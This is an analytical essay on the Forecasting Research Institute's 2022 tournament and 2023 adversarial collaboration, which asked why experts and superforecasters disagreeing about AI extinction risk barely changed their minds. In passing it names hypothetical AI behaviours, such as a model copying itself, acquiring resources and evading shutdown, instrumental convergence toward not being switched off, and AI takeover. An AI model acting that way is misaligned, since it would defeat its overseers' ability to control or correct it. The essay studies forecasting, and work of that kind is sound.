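# Whether Too Little Engagement or Too Little at Stake Explains Why AI Risk Debates Change Few Minds

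## What happened when experts and forecasters argued about AI risk?

Among people who have thought hard about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction this century, some put the chance near one in a thousand and others near one in four. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions on hard questions, recruited people with such opposing views and had them argue for months. Both times, the two sides ended nearly as far apart as they had begun.

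A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, such as a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. An update is a change in one person's forecast. Two groups converge when the gap between their forecasts narrows. People can update without converging if they all move the same way, and they can converge for reasons other than each other's arguments, such as news that reaches both groups.

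FRI recruited superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists whom Tetlock and colleagues identified in earlier tournaments for their unusually accurate forecasts on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. Nearly all of those questions were settled within two years. Domain experts work on the risk in question at universities, companies or think tanks. Neither group has a track record on questions about 2100, and nor does anyone else.

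### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The tournament's main report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's web pages, including *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverse the two totals. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and members of that movement worry about AI more than most people do.

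Karger described the set-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with experts from every field, where they compared notes and revised their forecasts. At the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued directly. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and the text runs to more than five million words. Some of the prize money rewarded persuasive explanations.

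Everyone answered a core set of questions about human extinction and about catastrophe, which FRI defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Each question came in versions for several dates, the last of them 2100. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on matters such as spending on the largest AI training runs. The median forecasts for 2100 were these, with specialists in the relevant field standing for the experts on AI and nuclear war:

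| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost identical |

(Karger at one point in the interview gives 6% and 1% as the AI figures; those are the totals for all causes.)

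Karger had wondered beforehand whether experts would give higher numbers for everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities poorly. The bottom row is evidence against this, since the two groups gave nearly identical estimates for risks such as asteroid strikes, where both could start from a historical record. On AI, which has no such record, their estimates differed by a factor of eight.

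The AI experts and superforecasters also disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In their written explanations, the less worried participants expected regulation, caution or technical fixes to keep a powerful system from causing a disaster.

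The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that few people changed their minds during the four-month tournament, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives to persuade others. The abstract of the full report, Karger (2023), *Forecasting existential risks*, describes "minimal convergence". Later results have not settled which side should have moved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

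### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI next tried to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the adversarial collaboration on AI that FRI ran over eight weeks in April and May 2023. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and the two try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

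The project had 22 participants, split evenly between a "skeptic" group and a "concerned" group. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. FRI expected each of them to forecast above 10%. The "skeptic" label is a little unfair, since several of the skeptics called themselves worried and one said that a 1% risk is high.

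FRI chose the skeptics partly because they had taken part in the XPT and still held low forecasts, so the selection may have excluded a minority whom argument could easily have persuaded. The project is therefore a good test of whether more and better discussion shifts people with settled views, but a weaker test of how it would affect someone new to the subject.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other camp. Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's forecast on the main question. Participants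 and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and four into longer exercises.

The skeptics worked for a median of 80 hours and the concerned group for a median of 31. Over that time, the skeptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several people attributed changes in their estimates to the news rather than the discussion.

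Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why the two groups still disagreed: poor engagement, different expectations about events before 2030, different expectations about the decades after that, and general differences of worldview. They found moderate evidence against poor engagement. Near-term differences also explained little, since the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. They found more support for differences in long-term expectations and worldview. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, though, the skeptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, not far below the concerned group's 40%. The skeptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly,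 while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived.

These findings describe what the two camps disagree about, but they do not fully explain why the disagreement survived. Expectations about 2060 and intuitions about how fast the world changes are open to argument, and the participants argued about them for two months.

### How much movement to expect from someone at 0.1%

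Part of why forecasts barely moved needs no special explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, as a matter of arithmetic, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to make a large upward update.

A coherent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, with each one weighted by how likely they think it is. If they expected tomorrow's evidence to raise their forecast on average, they would already have a reason to raise it now. Suppose, then, that someone at 0.1% believes there is a chance *h* that their forecast will one day reach 1%. In those cases it will be at least 1%. In all other cases it will be at least zero. So:

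0.1% ≥ (*h* × 1%) + ((1 − *h*) × 0%)

which gives *h* ≤ 0.1 / 1, or 10%. The bound applies to *ever* reaching 1%, even if the forecast later falls back, because the same sum works if one stops the clock at the moment the forecast first gets there. And 10% is generous. It requires the forecast to drop to exactly zero in the other nine cases out of ten. If it would only halve, to 0.05%, the most that the forecaster can allow is 0.05 / 0.95, a little over 5%. For reaching 20%, where the concerned group ended, the ceiling is 0.1 / 20, or one chance in 200.

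One of the project's cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their risk forecast from 0.1% to about 1%. Although that is a tenfold increase, a 1% chance of a 1% risk contributes only 0.01 percentage points to their present forecast. The other 0.09 points come from the 99% of cases in which no such finding appears, where the forecast falls to about 0.091%. A skeptic with these numbers therefore thinks it almost certain that no such finding will appear and that they will become very slightly less worried.

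If the concerned participants barely moved, the same arithmetic does not explain why. Someone at 25% could consistently allow as much as a 79% chance of one day dropping to 5%, if the forecast rose to 100% in the remaining cases (0.79 × 5% + 0.21 × 100% comes to about 25%). Even if it rose only to 40% in those cases, the chance of dropping to 5% could be about 43%.

This only partly excuses the skeptics, for two reasons. First, the bound applies to what forecasters can expect of their own future forecasts, and it doesn't show that 0.1% is correct. A reader who thinks the skeptics had never properly considered the case for AI risk can predict that considering it will raise their forecasts, even though the skeptics can't predict this of themselves. Second, the bound varies from person to person. The skeptics' starting forecasts ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, and someone at 0.5% can allow up to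 an even chance of reaching 1%.

Percentage points also make movement near zero look smaller than it is. In odds, the skeptics' median rose by about a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so the two changes were similar in size. This comparison is unreliable, though, because people handle very small probabilities badly, and the skeptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% may well be noise. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed the general public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, as a reader noted in a comment on FRI's announcement. An FRI employee replied that superforecasters and experts were probably less susceptible, but that forecasting at low probabilities had received very little study.

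### Three explanations

The experts could have changed their views a great deal but mostly did not, and the skeptics' initial views may or may not have been well informed. The three proposed explanations for the small change are that the participants spent too few hours, did not take in the opposing case, or had too little to gain from being right.

Readers of the XPT and people who had taken part in it complained about how much time participants had spent on AI risk and how well they knew the opposing case. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he wrote that two months of discussing it alongside a dozen other questions "probably isn't enough for even a smart person to wrap their ..." the topic. Other readers instead suspected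 that the experts spent too much time among people who agreed with them and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

Participants had their own complaints. Peter McCluskey, who was worried about AI, had spent so long on the forum LessWrong that he had nearly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and he was not ready to explain why it wasn't. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird saw comments and messages dwindle over the months. In a comment on FRI's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting, often for more than a week, for feedback on work they had by then forgotten. Another doubted that comment threads could work at all and had wanted to set up calls.

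People who spend more hours on a debate tend to understand the other side better, but not always. Someone can spend 80 hours defending a position without ever seeing the opposing one as its holders do, while a quick reader might grasp it in an afternoon. The two complaints therefore lead to different predictions.

If too little time was the problem, participants who spent more hours should have changed their views more, and a longer or more intensive exercise should have produced more convergence than a lighter one. New arguments should also still have been appearing when the project ended. If they had run out well before then, more time would mostly have led to repetition. Comparing participants by hours is less reliable than it sounds, because they largely chose their own hours, and those who worked longest may differ in other ways, such as how sure they were at the start.

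If people failed to take in the opposing case, they should be unable to restate it in terms its holders would accept, and those who restate it best should have moved furthest towards it. This explanation is easier to test, and FRI built the test into the 2023 project by having participants summarise each other's views. But a good summary is weak evidence that someone has appreciated the strength of an argument. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

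FRI's own researchers proposed the explanation from stakes. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already named slow feedback on accuracy as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. The journal article on the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), used the point to explain why participants did not change their minds. It says the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise each probability by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. It would be less puzzling if they were ordinary people, who look for confirmation of what they already think and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed by a mistake. Someone who is wrong about next year's election is soon publicly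 shown to be wrong, whereas XPT participants will not have to answer to their colleagues for forecasts about 2100.

In support, the authors report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. These findings fit the account but don't establish it. Someone who sincerely thinks AI will be manageable for some years and then become very dangerous would produce the same pattern of forecasts, even if the distant deadlines had no influence. The evidence also concerns the worried side, and doesn't explain why the superforecasters kept their views.

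If people rarely changed their minds because too little was at stake, the same people should revise their forecasts more on questions that resolve soon than on questions about 2100. Comparing the same people removes differences in temperament and ability. But a difference would not be conclusive, because near-term questions also attract more news, and people might revise more simply because they learn more.

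Both explanations could be true. People with little to gain from accuracy may put in fewer hours and read less of what they disagree with, so low stakes could be the reason they engage so briefly. One XPT participant engaged less than intended because the work took so much effort and they lost motivation, while another kept going partly for the money.

The XPT asked the same 169 people both kinds of question, but it could not directly test the prediction about stakes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had spread participants over so many short-run questions that too few people gave both an initial and a later forecast on any one of them to measure convergence. He called this a flaw of the project.

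## Did the participants spend enough hours?

The XPT lasted four months, but FRI never set how many hours participants should spend debating each other. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gave this as one reason the tournament may have been poorly suited to persuasion. Participants debated in writing on an online platform. They didn't have to join calls, and no moderator asked two people who kept disagreeing what their disagreement was based on.

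### Effort in the 2022 tournament

FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought this spread the discussion too thinly. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability, even though that would have meant ignoring most of the questions. Karger now also thinks FRI should have asked fewer questions.

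The two camps also didn't argue directly until the third stage. One participant recalled that by then they had been taking part for months, and that FRI no longer required any forum activity, though it had required some in the first team stage. The same participant later said that other causes mattered more, including biases on both sides, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

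Experts dropped out far more often than superforecasters, 51% against 19%, which left fewer people to argue the more worried camp's case. That camp had also started with fewer specialists. On the required question about extinction from AI, 88 superforecasters gave forecasts, against 27 AI experts and 44 other experts. On an optional question about the computing power behind the largest AI experiment, the counts were 33, 2 and 5. McCluskey suspected that this imbalance put mild peer pressure on the AI experts. One reader of FRI's announcement suggested that the time commitment also affected which experts took part. Superforecasters are used to spending their evenings on forecasting contests, but few academics do this, and those who do may be unusually open to odd ideas.

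The dropout makes it hard to tell how far anyone moved. On extinction from AI by 2100, Karger said, the median AI expert started at 6% and ended at 3%, while the median superforecaster started at 0.5% and ended at 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters moved away from them. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if one treats the forecasts as independent of each other, and Karger doesn't put much weight on it. The arguments may have reassured the experts, or the news may have done so, because more people were paying attention to AI safety that year. Unless both medians cover the same people, the experts' median would also fall if the most worried experts left early, even if nobody changed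 their mind. If the calmer ones left early, the median would understate how far the experts moved.

Karger called the dropout a big problem for measuring change, but he thinks most of the people who left would not have changed their forecasts anyway, because those who stayed did not. This is a guess, since the people who left gave no later forecasts, and someone who quits a debate out of boredom may differ from someone who stays with their mind already made up.

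The hours participants spent varied greatly in quality. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the two would get no further. Another participant estimated that only about a third of their group joined the discussion at all.

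### Whether the arguments ran out

Participants gave the XPT less effort than FRI had hoped, but more effort might not have moved them. McCluskey found the first round of persuasion moderately productive. The persuasion stages then dragged on for nearly three months, and in his experience the discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. Near the end, his team spent a fair amount of time writing a wiki of its reasoning and reading other teams' wikis, but he rarely found an important point in them that his own team had overlooked.

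Participants did change their forecasts when new considerations came up. McCluskey, relying heavily on Ord, had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from causes other than human activity at 0.01%. He raised it to 2% after someone mentioned alien invasion and FRI confirmed that it would count. One of the experts recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their risk estimates by pointing out things they had not thought of or clearing up misreadings of the questions, though the overall effect was small. Karger saw similar exchanges, in which one person pointed out a key fact and the other conceded that they had forgotten it.

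So at least some participants updated readily when they heard something new, and after a few weeks McCluskey's team was hearing very little that was new. This is evidence against the idea that a fifth or sixth month of the same discussion would have brought the camps together, but weaker evidence that a different use of the time would have failed. Participants can run out of new arguments long before they know enough to judge the ones they have heard. McCluskey never found a way to get the superforecasters who dismissed recent AI progress as hype to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed.

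### The eight-week collaboration

The adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 removed several of these obstacles. It had one main question instead of 59, and the two camps engaged with each other throughout. Rosenberg and colleagues report that FRI asked each of the 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants for 3 to 10 hours a week, or 24 to 80 hours over the eight weeks. FRI paid them by the hour up to the weekly limit, and some continued unpaid. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours in total. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, the paid maximum, while the median concerned participant spent 31, not much more than the minimum.

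Part of the difference came from the study's design. FRI asked the skeptics to first read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this century decisive, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy. But the skeptics also generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons.

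Participants had about four one-hour calls each with the other camp, held fortnightly. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, steering the discussion and asking follow-up questions, and left a few unmoderated. On the forum, moderators started threads on the main areas of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

Most of the median skeptic's 80 hours were not spent in conversation. Four calls take four hours, and the question sessions took three. The 33 short forecasts, at the recommended ten minutes each, would take five and a half hours, and the four longer ones about an hour each. That makes roughly 17 hours, which leaves about 63 for reading, forum posts and writing. The median concerned participant did not have the question sessions, and the same calculation leaves them about 17 hours for reading, forum posts and writing. Someone who believes that people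 change their minds mainly by talking to each other could reasonably say that the project tested about four hours of talk per person.

At the start and end of the project, the two groups gave these chances of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
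| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed by about five percentage points, and a rise in the skeptics' median accounted for 0.02 of those points. The skeptics' mean fell because the highest forecasts in their group came down. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, not counting one who only corrected a typo in the initial forecast, and four lowered theirs. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

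A five-to-four split among the skeptics is about what one would expect if their changes were noise. The concerned group's changes are harder to dismiss as noise because all six went the same way. If each person were as likely to go up as down, the chance of that would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. This doesn't show that arguments caused the changes, because all six were also reading the same news.

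### What the concerned participants gave as reasons

GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to respond to it. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited such responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public attitudes and a public statement by leading figures in the field made a slowdown or halt in AI capabilities research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because people in relevant positions were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they had not really included in their original model, and concluding that the EU and the US would probably adopt some helpful rules.

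These three people account for most of the group's movement. The concerned group's mean fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points in total across its 11 members. The three people's changes add up to 38 of those points, about three quarters, and the fall from 60% to 30% alone makes up 30. The person who went from 25% to 20% also matches the group's median at both dates. The median of 11 forecasts is the sixth-highest, so the headline result for the concerned group may reflect one participant's reading of the news.

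The count of three in six somewhat overstates the case for attributing all of this to outside events. The participant who moved from 21% to 18% described thinking more deeply about a subject they had left out, which one would hope a long exercise would prompt regardless of the news. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, a point about the evidence that the two camps discussed. Another gave no reason.

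One participant had moved some probability from "existential catastrophe" to an AI "takeover" that does not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) definition of such a catastrophe, and so may have been just as worried at the end as at the beginning. Ryan Greenblatt raised a related problem in a comment on FRI's forum post *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. He expected that in most takeovers the economy would grow and some humans would survive, so FRI's definition would capture only about a quarter of the catastrophes that mattered. Rosenberg replied that FRI had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median skeptic put the probability of that at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. The skeptics' figure therefore differs by a factor of about eight between the two definitions, but the gap between the groups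 is wide under both.

### What 22 people can show

Rosenberg and colleagues treat the project as moderate evidence against the view that the camps kept disagreeing because they engaged poorly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he thought FRI could reject that view, though he allowed that readers might disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues' assessment seems more accurate.

FRI had no control group of similar people who gave forecasts at the beginning of April and the end of May but did not debate in between, so we can't tell what effect the eight weeks of debate had. If concerned people in such a group had also lowered their forecasts from 25% to 20%, the debate would have had no effect on the concerned side. If their forecasts had fallen further, the debate would have kept the concerned participants from lowering theirs as much. Even the skeptics' steady forecasts are hard to interpret,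 because news of GPT-4 might have pushed them up while the discussion pushed them down, or the reverse.

The hours participants worked are also weak evidence, because they chose their own hours and the two groups differed in many other ways. The skeptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned group but did not move further in either direction, which seems to count against the time explanation. However, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) noted that the skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and answered their emails, and suggested that they may be more conscientious people. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience. If so, we can't learn much about how another 50 hours would have affected an AI safety researcher who worked 31 by comparing them with a skeptic who worked 80. The concerned participants also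 spent hardly any time on material that FRI had picked to challenge them, since the extra reading and expert sessions were for the skeptics.

FRI's choice of participants has drawn the most argument, because it took its skeptics from people who had stayed below 1% through the XPT.

Well over half of the XPT's superforecasters would have passed the cutoff, since their median forecast ended at 0.38%. Even with the cutoff, not every skeptic started the new project below 1%, perhaps because the new question also covered collapse. The highest started at 3%, the same figure given for a skeptic under the alias Eve in a worked example in *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public archive of the project's anonymised data and code. But the group's starting median was 0.10%, about a quarter of the XPT superforecasters' figure, even though the new question covered more. Picking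 people for the quality of their explanations may also have favoured those with the most carefully developed arguments for their view.

In a long exchange in the comments under the announcement about whether such a sample can show anything, David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not in the collaboration, argued that it showed a good deal. Mathers wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when one fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records, this is a strong sign that it isn't good enough to be an exception. Mathers also thought the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. Mathers would have read the exercise quite differently if the skeptics had risen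 even to 1% or 2%.

One reply pointed out that the superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several of the concerned participants had records at least as good. Mathers answered that the point did not require the skeptics to be right about AI, only to have found the argument weak after spending hours on it. Mathers conceded that this would be less clear if the argument depended on technical knowledge the skeptics lacked.

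A participant in the collaboration then objected that FRI had selected the skeptics for confidently disagreeing, so failing to convince them was "very different" evidence from failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics sided with Mathers. This person wrote that the skeptics' estimates started low because of how the group was selected, but could still have risen by a few points once deeper engagement exposed holes in their early thinking, and they did not.

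Mathers conceded having overstated the case and restated the argument using both projects. The superforecasters in the XPT, whom FRI had not picked for their views on AI, were not persuaded. Critics said they had spent too little time and met the wrong experts. FRI then gave a more skeptical subset far more time and better-chosen opponents, and they were not persuaded either. Mathers concluded that the less skeptical superforecasters would probably not have been persuaded under those conditions.

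This is a fair argument, and the best available reason to doubt that time was the main problem, but its last step is weak. Neither project put a broad set of superforecasters through 80 hours of argument. The XPT had a broad set but little engagement, and the collaboration had deep engagement but from people who had already heard the case for AI risk and stayed below 1%. The collaboration lacked superforecasters at 1% or more, who seem likelier to have been undecided and for whom more hours might have mattered most.

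It may also be unrealistic to expect argument to produce agreement, since adversarial collaborations seldom do. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had taken part in such projects said whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave answers along the lines of "it's complicated". Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. By a simple count, FRI's participants moved more, with 15 of the 22 changing their estimate for some reason other than a typo, but most of the changes were small compared with the gap between the camps.

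Karger replies that critics could say any study needed more time. He told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in the collaboration had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and that he saw no evidence they would have agreed after 1,000. Critics who think 80 hours is too few should explain what participants would do in the next hundred, especially if McCluskey is right that the XPT's discussions had mostly stopped producing new points within weeks. But the projects also provide no evidence against a large effect of 1,000 hours. To test this, FRI would have to assign people to longer or shorter versions of the same exercise instead of letting them choose.

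The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) ideas for more intensive future studies include recruiting fewer participants who work particularly well together, giving them a team of researchers for support, asking for a longer commitment, and having them spend time together in person. But Karger said FRI's next large study, on nuclear risk, would survey 100 nuclear experts and perhaps survey them again later, without asking them to debate each other in between. FRI chose this design because the XPT had lost half its experts in four months and the forecasts had hardly changed between start and finish.

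## Did each side take in the other's case?

Critics who said that participants had not really read the opposing case could have meant that participants had never seen it, or that they had seen it but could not restate it in words its holders would accept. Critics could also have meant that participants could restate the case but had never worked through it as its holders had, following each step, raising objections and learning how the holders answered them. Whether someone has worked through a case is harder to check, since a person who has done so can still reject it. FRI chose some of what participants read and tested whether they could restate the opposing case, but neither of its projects tested whether anyone had worked through it.

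### What participants saw

The XPT's notes on AI risk included seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the estimates of Toby Ord and of Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, as the most alarmed position and had not wanted to go beyond them. Another guessed that one in eight of their group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and put in their own numbers. Those people had at least seen an argument, unlike anyone who looked only at the list of estimates. A biology expert with little to add on AI went along with everyone else's predictions.

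For the 2023 collaboration, FRI did assign reading, but only to the skeptics, who got Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* and the question sessions with specialists. At least one skeptic took in some of the reading, and mentioned the risk of extinction from "AGI or PASTA" when writing about economic growth. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common term for AI that matches people across most tasks, but PASTA is Karnofsky's own abbreviation for AI that automates scientific and technological progress.

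The concerned group got no matching list of skeptical writing. FRI therefore did less to address readers' suspicion that the concerned experts mostly talked to each other. In the final survey, one skeptic complained that the concerned group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity".

Some of the case never reached the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a concerned participant, under the alias Ume, who thought researchers could reach superintelligence by cleverly combining existing methods, given enough computing power, but declined to say more in "a relatively public setting". In the XPT, superforecasters doubted that synthetic biology was as dangerous as the biology expert believed, and the expert could not persuade them, partly because of the tournament's rules on hazardous information. The skeptics could hardly update on reasons they never heard. They were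 also right to give little weight to the claim that such reasons existed, since people with weak reasons can make the same claim.

### Restating the other side

In the fortnightly calls of 2023, the members of each pair had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments each side had made. Rosenberg and colleagues could then compare the arguments each camp listed for its own side with those the other camp listed for it.

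One of the skeptics' main arguments was that, as the skeptic James wrote, "extinction or near-extinction is really hard". Pascal, from the concerned group, summarised the skeptics as holding that killing everyone is really hard and that with current technology the chance is something like 0.1%. Without the aliases, a reader could not tell which camp had written which. Wesley, also from the concerned group, restated a real argument but captured only part of the skeptics' view. He wrote that a few survivors would be enough to stop FRI's question from resolving as extinction. If that were the skeptics' whole point, the two groups should have given similar forecasts on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, where a few survivors make no difference. Instead, the skeptics gave 1% and the concerned group gave 32%.

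Another concerned participant, Yael, gave "extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for the skeptics and "non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for the concerned side. An outcome is conjunctive if many things all have to happen to bring it about. Each camp thinks its own expected outcome is the default and the other camp's requires many unlikely events. Someone who can write both arguments understands the dispute well, but writing them doesn't help with choosing between them.

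FRI sorted the survey answers under headings. The skeptics gave six kinds of argument for their own view, and the concerned group's summary covered four of them:

| Skeptics' own arguments | In the concerned group's summary? |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples | Yes |
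| Humans will probably solve the problems of alignment and control | Yes, as a general ability to stop dangerous AI |
| There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | No |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | No |

The two missing arguments concern how soon AI will far surpass humans and how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction. The omission matters because Rosenberg and colleagues name both subjects among the four main drivers of the long-term disagreement. It is only partial, though. Quentin, on the concerned side, said the skeptics' most interesting point was the delay in building AI into the economy, and Zoe noted that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to.

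The skeptics did a little better, reproducing five of the concerned group's six arguments. They also added one that the concerned group mentioned much less, that people should be very cautious about extremely dangerous scenarios even if these are unlikely. This is a reason to act on a small probability, but it gives no reason to think the probability is large. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can accept the argument without raising that estimate, which may be why the skeptics considered it one of the other side's best points.

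These comparisons are between groups, so a camp does well if a few of its members name an argument. One of the concerned group's central arguments is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and not being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues quote two skeptics, Blake and Eve, who listed it. But Claire, another skeptic, wrote that AI was "just as possible/probable" to become benevolent as malevolent, and Gus thought of extinction as a risk from AI becoming sentient. Neither remark addresses the argument, which doesn't depend on AI being malicious or sentient. Their answers are what one would expect from people who had heard the case for AI risk without working through that part of it, though Claire and Gus may have understood the argument and found it too weak to mention.

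The test was also fairly lenient. FRI's own staff grouped the answers and judged how similar they were. A harder version would have mixed the summaries together without names and asked members of each camp to pick out the ones written by outsiders.

FRI asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong. Blake's summary of the concerned side's case, written in that side's voice, included a complaint about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

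Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main source of disagreement, though they caution that some participants may still have misunderstood each other and that a deeper understanding may take longer. They seem right about gross misunderstanding, since each camp plainly knew most of what the other thought. Their caution applies most to the question of what AI systems would want, where the concerned group's summary left out the skeptics' argument and some of the skeptics' answers did not address the concerned group's argument.

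### Complaints from both directions

The XPT had no test of restatement, so the evidence on how well people understood each other there comes mostly from participants' recollections. McCluskey, who could not get the skeptics to look closely at why he thought recent AI progress was more than hype, did get through to one person. This teammate thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the teammate came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that he had several other doubts of the same kind and never got round to describing them. (A reader later objected that Pearl's methods mostly assume a causal structure and that learning one from raw data remains unsolved, so the teammate may have given way too easily.)

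McCluskey partly blamed himself for the wider failure. He could see how someone who followed AI through headlines would conclude that people had been overhyping it for 75 years. He had the impression that the most general AI systems had gone from covering under 1% of human cognition a decade earlier to about 10% in 2022, but he could not support this with evidence. So the skeptics had no worked-out argument on this point to study, even if they were willing to.

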